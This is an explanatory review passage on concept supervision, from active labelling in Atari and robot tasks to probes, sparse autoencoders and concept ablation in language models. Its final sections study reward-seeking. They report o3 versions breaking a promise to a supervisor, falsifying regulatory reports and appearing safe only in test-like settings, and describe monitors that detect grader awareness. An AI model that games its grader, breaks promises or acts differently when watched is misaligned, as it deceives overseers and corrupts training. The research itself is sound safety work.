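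First, the current policy plays, and the program keeps each state with a probability of 2% in one environment and 10% in the others. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would waste most of the labels. Play continues until there are four to ten times as many candidate states as labels.

Next, five separate concept predictors, trained on the labels collected so far, predict the concepts in each candidate state. The annotator labels the states where they disagree most. For a concept with a fixed list of values, the disagreement is

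$$\alpha(s)=1-\max_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}\big[g_i(s)=c\big]$$

where $g_i(s)$ is the value that predictor $i$ gives. If three predictors output "facing right", one "up" and one "left", the disagreement is $1-3/5=0.4$. If all five agree, it is zero. For continuous concepts, the program uses the variance of the five predictions. It retrains the predictors after each batch of labels and then picks the next batch.

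Ye and colleagues tested this in five environments where the agent sees only images. In a version of CartPole, they used 500 labels over four rounds. Each round had 125 labels for 1,250 candidates, drawn from about 62,500 steps of play. The other environments were DoorKey (fetching a key to open a door), DynamicObstacles (reaching a square while avoiding two moving balls), Boxing and Pong. The table gives rewards as a share of the reward of a policy trained on correct concept values.

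| Environment | States labelled, LICORICE | States labelled, joint training | Reward with correct labels, LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o's labels, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 13% |

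LICORICE did almost as well as joint training with unlimited labels, which earned between 97% and 100% but used roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times as many labels. How the labels were chosen mattered most in CartPole and DoorKey, where the best simpler method earned 36% and 89% respectively. In the other three environments, at least one simpler method with the same label budget earned 96% or more.

The most useful part of the method also varied between environments. The reward fell to 53% in CartPole with a single round instead of several, and to 78% in DoorKey without the spacing between states. It fell to 58% in DynamicObstacles without the disagreement step, though results varied greatly between runs. In Boxing, removing any one part lowered the reward by at most two percentage points.

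These budgets understate the work a person would have to do. Each label gives the values of all the concepts in a state, so labelling 5,000 states of Pong, which has seven concepts, takes 35,000 values. Ye and colleagues also tried several budgets and numbers of rounds before choosing these, and someone without a simulator would have to label the states for those trials too. In the main experiments, the correct values came from the environments' code or memory, not from people. A person could mark where the ball is, but would struggle to give the paddle's jerk (how fast its acceleration changes), which is one of the Pong concepts.

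High reward did not require accurate concept predictions. With only 1,000 labels, the Pong agent earned 99% of the maximum reward, although its predictor got 65% of concept values wrong. Many of the wrong predictions were probably close to the correct value, because only exact matches counted as correct and most concepts had more than a hundred possible values.

### Vision-language models as labellers

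A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, could label the concepts instead of a person. Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It worked fairly well in the two simple grid environments but failed in the other three (see the last column of the table).

In CartPole, GPT-4o estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well but not their speeds, which it had to infer from several frames. In Boxing and Pong, it got more than 80% of values wrong. Even in DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. More GPT-4o labels did not reliably help. In Boxing, the agent earned 34% of the maximum reward with 1,000 labels and 22% with 3,000.

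Newer models are better at this, though unevenly. In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) asked three models to locate the objects in frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, including many hard cases. Claude 4 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.715, compared with 0.189 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.124 for GPT-4o. Claude's score rose from about 0.3 on frames at the console's own resolution to 0.68 on the same frames enlarged to 1280 by 720 pixels. GPT-4o might therefore have done somewhat better in the LICORICE experiments with larger pictures.

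*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave later models multiple-choice questions about ten Atari games. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was visible in a single frame, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered 91% of them. Questions about movement were harder: GPT-5.4 scored highest with 74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 60% and 69%, depending on how long it reasoned. There were only 20 questions of each kind, and choosing "left" or "right" is easier than giving a position to the pixel. More recent models may do better.

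Designers can calculate speeds from the positions in successive frames, as SCoBots do, instead of asking for movement labels. But this requires precise positions. If each position has an independent error of about 3 pixels, the difference between two positions has an error of about $3\sqrt{2}\approx4.2$ pixels, so a ball that moves 4 pixels per step could appear still.

### Labels for robots

Yes-or-no concepts are easier to label than coordinates, and many robot tasks can use them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get these labels from a vision-language model: measuring how well a picture matches a phrase, running an object detector, or asking whether the concept is present.

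*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the third way for four tasks on a real robot arm, such as heating bread in a microwave. GPT-5.1 answered between 11 and 21 yes-or-no questions about each frame it was shown, such as whether the microwave door was open. To save money, the team asked only about the first of every 50 frames and copied the answers to the rest, so some labels are wrong if the door moves in between. A decision tree then learnt to choose the robot's next skill from the predicted concepts.

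The team measured how much of each task the robot completed before its first wrong choice. When the tree also received the concepts from the previous step, it averaged 95%, 85% and 95% on three tasks and 37% on making coffee. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly averaged 43%, 68%, 20% and 5% on the same tasks. In offline tests, the trees did much worse when their labels came from matching pictures to phrases. The tree learnt from an expert's choices, though, so it never had to explore or learn from reward.

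A language model can also define each concept once instead of labelling every state. In *GRAIL* (2026), a language model writes a short function for each concept, such as "left of", and the agent uses this function as a guide while learning what the concept means in its own environment. The number of queries to the language model then depends on the number of concepts, not on how long the agent trains.

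Mao and colleagues trained a robot policy to reproduce object masks as a side task, but the masks were often wrong. In a separate check, the masks' average overlap with the true object ranged from 0.91 for a block to 0.007 for a stove knob, where 1 is a perfect match. The method still beat the alternatives on the knob task. When the researchers corrupted the masks until only 25% of the pixels were correct, it succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task. On a real robot arm, it lifted the object in 8 of 10 attempts.

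This robustness may partly mean that the policy did not depend much on the masks. Inverting half the pixels in a mask at random removes all its information about the object, yet Mao and colleagues describe performance as nearly unaffected by mask errors across the range they tested. If a policy works equally well with meaningless labels, the labels can't be what keeps it from using a shortcut.

### Random errors

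Random errors matter less as the number of labels grows. Suppose an annotator gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, regardless of what is in the picture. With enough labels, the best prediction is a 0.9 probability of "yes" when the concept is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and both values still round to the correct answer.

A shortage of labels affects rare concepts most. If an opponent is within reach in 1% of states, 1,000 labelled states contain about 10 examples. An annotator who is right 90% of the time labels about 9 of them "yes", but also labels about 99 of the other 990 states "yes", so only about one "yes" label in twelve is correct. Many concepts that matter for safety are also rare.

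Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random and measured the effect on bird classifiers. Classification accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean labels to about 58% with 10% of labels flipped, 50% with 20% flipped and 4% with 40% flipped. Average concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%, because the damage was concentrated in about a quarter of the concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the prediction were all in this group.

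Policies can also be sensitive to small losses in concept accuracy. Raman and colleagues found that CartPole agents scored 77 out of 100 when concept predictors were 95% accurate, but only 43 when they were 85% accurate. At 95% accuracy, agents scored 93 in MiniGrid but did not reach a near-perfect score in Pong or insulin dosing.

### Errors that follow the spurious feature

More labels don't help if the labeller itself uses a shortcut. Suppose a vision-language model labels the ball's half of the screen in Pong by looking at the opponent's paddle. In the earlier invented example, the two are in the same half 99% of the time, so only 1% of the labels are wrong. Every wrong label gives the paddle's half instead of the ball's, so a predictor trained on these labels will be right only half the time once the paddle stops moving, even though they are much more accurate than labels with 10% random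 errors.

Vision-language models make errors of this kind. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found that models recognised objects less reliably when the things that usually accompany them were missing. When those things were present without the object, the models were over ten times as likely to report an object that wasn't there. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from GPT-4o's mistakes and wrote new questions about them. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of these deliberately hard questions correctly. Training on examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement extended to types the model had not seen. Larger models alone may not solve the problem, according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which studied models that match pictures to text.

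A small set of human labels could catch such errors if it included states where the concept and the spurious feature have different values. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes using a few human annotations to improve labels from a vision-language model. A random sample would be less useful for Pong, because only about one frame in a hundred has the ball and the paddle in different halves of the screen.

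The disagreement step in LICORICE might find these frames. If some of the five predictors follow the ball and others follow the paddle, they disagree exactly when the two are apart, and those frames go to the annotator. But if all five follow the paddle, they agree and the program skips the frames. CoinRun's original levels have no frames that separate the coin from the end of the level, so the step would find nothing there. Some evidence supports choosing labels by uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues report that labelling the most uncertain concepts removes reasoning shortcuts with fewer labels, provided the uncertainty estimates come from methods designed for this purpose. Ordinary estimates were often uninformative.

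None of the studies that trained policies with these labels tested for shortcuts. Ye, Raman, Mao, Wen and their colleagues measured reward, task success or concept accuracy, but did not change a spurious feature after training to see whether the agent had relied on it. The LICORICE agent for Pong would be a good candidate for this test because its seven concepts describe only the ball and the agent's own paddle. The opponent's position could reach the action selector only through errors in the concept predictor, and running the agent on LazyEnemy would show whether it does.

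### The worst case

High average accuracy can't rule out a serious failure, because the harm depends on where the errors fall. Raman and colleagues prove that if every concept predictor makes some errors, an adversary who chooses where they occur can give any concept set the worst possible abstraction error.

The proof takes the two states whose returns differ most and, in one of them, flips every concept that differs between the two, so the policy receives the same concept values in both. In an environment with 10,000 states, this can happen even if each predictor is 99.99% accurate, because each needs to be wrong in only one state. If a warehouse robot's predictors are wrong in the state where a person is standing in front of it, the robot acts as if the path were clear.

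The result concerns the worst state, so the average return may hardly change. Real errors also don't come from an adversary. But predictors that share a network and training data can easily fail together on an unusual picture, and these joint failures are closer to the worst case than independent random errors.

### Correcting concepts while the agent runs

People can also correct wrong concept values after training. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the concept values of trained agents, in most environments by changing each value at random 20% of the time. The errors greatly reduced the reward, which recovered as the researchers corrected more concepts, starting with the most useful ones. In DoorKey, correcting only whether the door was open sometimes changed a wrong action into the right one.

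Raman and colleagues weakened agents by shortening their training, then corrected a random half of the agents' concepts. The concepts chosen by DRS gave the highest reward after correction in all four environments, leading by 87% in MiniGrid and 40% in CartPole but only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. DRS-log sometimes did worse after correction, probably because it had chosen concepts to suit the predictors' original accuracy.

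Correcting an agent's concepts requires more labelling. A full run of CartPole lasts 500 steps, so correcting every step of one run takes as many labels as LICORICE used in all of training. In the tag game, too, a program had to supply the correct values at every step.

Park and colleagues reduce this cost by first correcting the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. This works when the wrong predictions are uncertain, but a predictor that relies on the opponent's paddle may be confident when it is wrong.

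The decision trees that Wen and colleagues use make it easier to find the concept to correct. In one case, the robot had put bread in the microwave and then chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting it to 1 made the robot choose correctly. The team finds such errors by comparing the path the tree took with the nearest path that leads to the correct skill, so someone has to know what the robot should have done.

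Correcting a model's concepts can't fully repair the damage from bad labels, because the part of the model that uses the concepts also learnt from those labels. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept in the bird classifier trained with 40% of its labels flipped, its accuracy rose to only 53.1%. The classifier trained on clean labels reached 74.3% without corrections.

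## Concept supervision in language models

A large language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its reward often comes only at the end of an answer. Each layer turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. No layer has one number for "distance to the coin" and another for "pit ahead", so researchers have to search the activations for concepts after the model has learnt them.

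Researchers usually look for a direction in the model's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is another list of the same length, the product $v\cdot h$ measures how strongly the activations point along $v$. If the product is high for flattering answers and low for others, researchers may call $v$ the flattery direction.

A concept label specifies what a unit should mean during training, whereas the name given to a direction is an interpretation that someone adds later. The model's output also doesn't have to depend on the named directions, because the rest of the network can bypass them, like a very large residual in a concept bottleneck model.

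### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model's weights. A probe needs labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false, so its designers must choose the concept in advance.

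An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that the probe itself also learns. A flexible probe might work out the concept from details that the model never combined. Researchers often use a simpler probe as a precaution, though they disagree about whether simplicity is the right standard. A more direct check is to change the activations along $w$ and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

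A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind Zhang and colleagues' reward model, finds directions without labels. It expands the activations into a much longer list of features $z$ and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat{h}=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$, which favours accurate rebuilt activations with most features at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction for one feature. A person or another language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

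A probe is trained on labels that someone supplies for one chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of features without such labels, and someone then checks the names given to them. A large autoencoder may also split one behaviour into several narrow features, so marking only one of them as unwanted could leave the rest in place.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such directions to control what a model learns from further training. The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Someone examines the texts that activate each candidate and marks the unwanted ones. The model then trains on the usual examples, but at chosen layers a program removes the marked directions from the activations:

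$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the unwanted directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other. For a single direction $v$, the formula becomes $h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$. If $h=(2,1)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, then $v\cdot h=2$ and $h'=(0.8,-0.6)$. The new activations have no component along $v$, since $0.6\times0.8-0.8\times0.6=0$.

The model has to produce the training answers without the removed information, so training is less likely to strengthen behaviour that depends on it. After training, the projection is switched off and the concept becomes available again. Delfosse and colleagues' pruned Pong agent, by contrast, never got the opponent's position back. Restoring the concept makes sense for a language model, which may need a person's gender to translate a sentence correctly even if gender shouldn't affect its guess about the person's job.

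Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on tasks whose training examples contained spurious cues and on emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the marked directions cut misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, so they don't establish that the method works when a model generates its own training data by exploring.

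Because the projection is linear, it removes only what can be read along the marked directions. A later layer may still be able to reconstruct the concept from other activations or from the text itself, much as "beach" and "water" replaced "sea" in the bird classifier after deletion. A person who checks only the marked directions would miss this.

### Choosing what preference data may teach

Designers need some idea of what a model will learn from the training data in order to mark the right directions. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict this before training. They worked with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Dolci, a public dataset in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for groups of features that were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

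Across groups of features, the changes predicted from these differences explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes after training ($R^2=0.9$). Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2=0.58$), partly because some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The search also showed that Dolci rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on a test of safe refusals.

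Once a person has decided that a concept is unwanted, the designers can subtract it from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

The score $s$ measures how strongly response $y$ to prompt $x$ expresses the concept. It can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a direction. To see what the subtraction does, it helps to know the best policy under the usual training objective, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from its starting policy $\pi_0$:

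$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose bullet points raise the reward by 1 without improving the answer, and $\beta=0.5$. Training then makes the version with bullet points $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times as likely, relative to the plain version, as it was before. If $\lambda s$ is 1 for the version with bullet points and 0 for the plain one, this advantage disappears. A larger $\lambda$ would discourage bullet points even where they help.

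To test this and three other methods, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the data to show an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. Three of the methods greatly reduced the trait: subtracting its score, asking for it in the prompt during training but not afterwards, and pushing the activations towards it during training. In the last two, the temporary change already accounts for the trait, so the model has less need to learn it. The fourth method, deleting individual tokens that expressed the trait, worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

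Deleting tokens worked well for undoing the heavy formatting learned from Dolci itself, probably because an emoji or a dash is easy to locate. Subtracting a classifier's score also worked well, but the results depended on which classifier was used.

These experiments used direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs and has the same objective as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model does not generate new responses and receive rewards for them, so it cannot find unusual responses that get a misleading score. Nobody had to label each response by hand for the unwanted concepts, but the original preference labels were still necessary. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the examples that defined each planted trait, and a person had to decide which concepts to block.

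### Internal features as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, in long answers to factual questions. Checking every claim with a web search would have been expensive, so they based part of the reward on probes of the model's activations, which contained useful information about which claims were false.

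The method has four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, which the original model supplies.
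4. Reinforcement learning updates the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new response, rather than those of the model in training. Training on an internal measure can make that measure less reliable.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, mostly by inserting corrections into answers as the model wrote them. Without any help from the probes, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original. Another 35 percentage points came from the inserted corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31% without reinforcement learning.

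The 10% improvement does not seem to come from less detailed answers. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer on average, compared with 63.6 before training, and its scores on most standard tests hardly changed. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

Gemini also labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results. A systematic error in its labels could therefore have affected both the training and the test, although Prasad and colleagues checked a sample of the labels by hand. People's only other role in the supervision was to choose the concept. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search for every reward.

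The probes also extracted information that the model could not express well in words. In a separate test without reinforcement learning, the original model wrote 256 responses to each false claim. Choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by the model's own ratings from 1 to 10.

Other methods use no concept labels. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including Reinforcement Learning from Internal Feedback, which trains a model on its own internal signals with no external reward. This saves labelling but leaves no independent definition of what the signal should measure, whereas Prasad and colleagues' probes had to match the results of web searches.

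### When the grader is the spurious feature

Language models can learn a shortcut that a CoinRun agent could not, because they can reason about the grader, the program or model that scores their answers in training. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat in a video game that earns points by spinning in circles. The boat's policy is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward. A language model that considers cheating on a coding test, and refrains only because a grader might notice, is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

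More varied training can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the wall, but it cannot distinguish in the same way a model that pursues the intended goal from one that does whatever the grader rewards. A competent reward-seeker also behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. If the grader rewards something else, training favours the reward-seeker, so no training environment can penalise a model for predicting the grader correctly.

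The usual performance tests can miss such shortcuts too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four controlled environments in which language models learnt, for example, to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases the normal score stayed the same or rose as the shortcut became more common.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell the two goals apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain feature $f$, such as double quotation marks in code, while users or the developer want single ones. The other copy gets the reverse. The measure is

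$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ is the preference of the users or developer, and $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often the model's output has the feature. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. The opposing preference is essential. Without it, a model might use double quotation marks because it infers that users want whatever the grader rewards.

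Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test. The documents describe only what people and graders want, never how AI models behave, so the model has no example to imitate. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers checked every underlying scenario by hand, and a language model expanded each into about 4,600 documents. No one labels concepts in the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

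The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of reinforcement learning | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, developer wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, developer wants the task finished | Gap |
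|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore depended on a changed belief about what the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

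The average grader gap over 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices also rose during training, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and the developer, changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uncertain in the other two. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as better recall of the documents in later versions of the model, but found that none adequately explained the rise.

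To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. But on the other three coding tests, the version trained to please users followed the grader slightly more often than the user. The researchers think this version had learnt its goal less thoroughly, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

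They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flawed coding tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes this kind of training, using reinforcement learning on the same two base models. The average grader gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

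In this work, reinforcement learning produced the reward-seeking tendency, and supervised fine-tuning on documents was used to measure it. The result may not hold for every model trained by reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 had a different training run, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

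### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, the variety of the training environments might explain some of the difference between models. Van der Weij and colleagues introduce a method that could help test this, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

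Simple arithmetic makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose a model trains for a million episodes, split evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100,000 episodes if there are 10 environments, but in only 1,000 episodes if there are 1,000 environments. Working out what the grader wants can help in all million episodes in both cases, so training can reinforce it equally often.

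The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be. The relationship is roughly a power law, which appears as a straight line on a log-log plot. If the slope of that line were −1, a strategy ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety. The slope for a large language model is unknown.

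Varied training still removes shortcuts that work in only a few environments, but the model may then learn either to do the intended task or to predict the grader. We can't tell which it has learned from the number of environments.

Probes could help distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues cite results from Anthropic on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. Pushing the model's activations away from the grader representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is evidence that it was using the representation.

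Designers could try to project such a direction out during reinforcement learning, as concept ablation fine-tuning does in supervised training. This could make a model much worse at writing software, because the model has to process information about the tests its code must pass, and the direction for "what the grader checks" may overlap with the one for "what the code should do".
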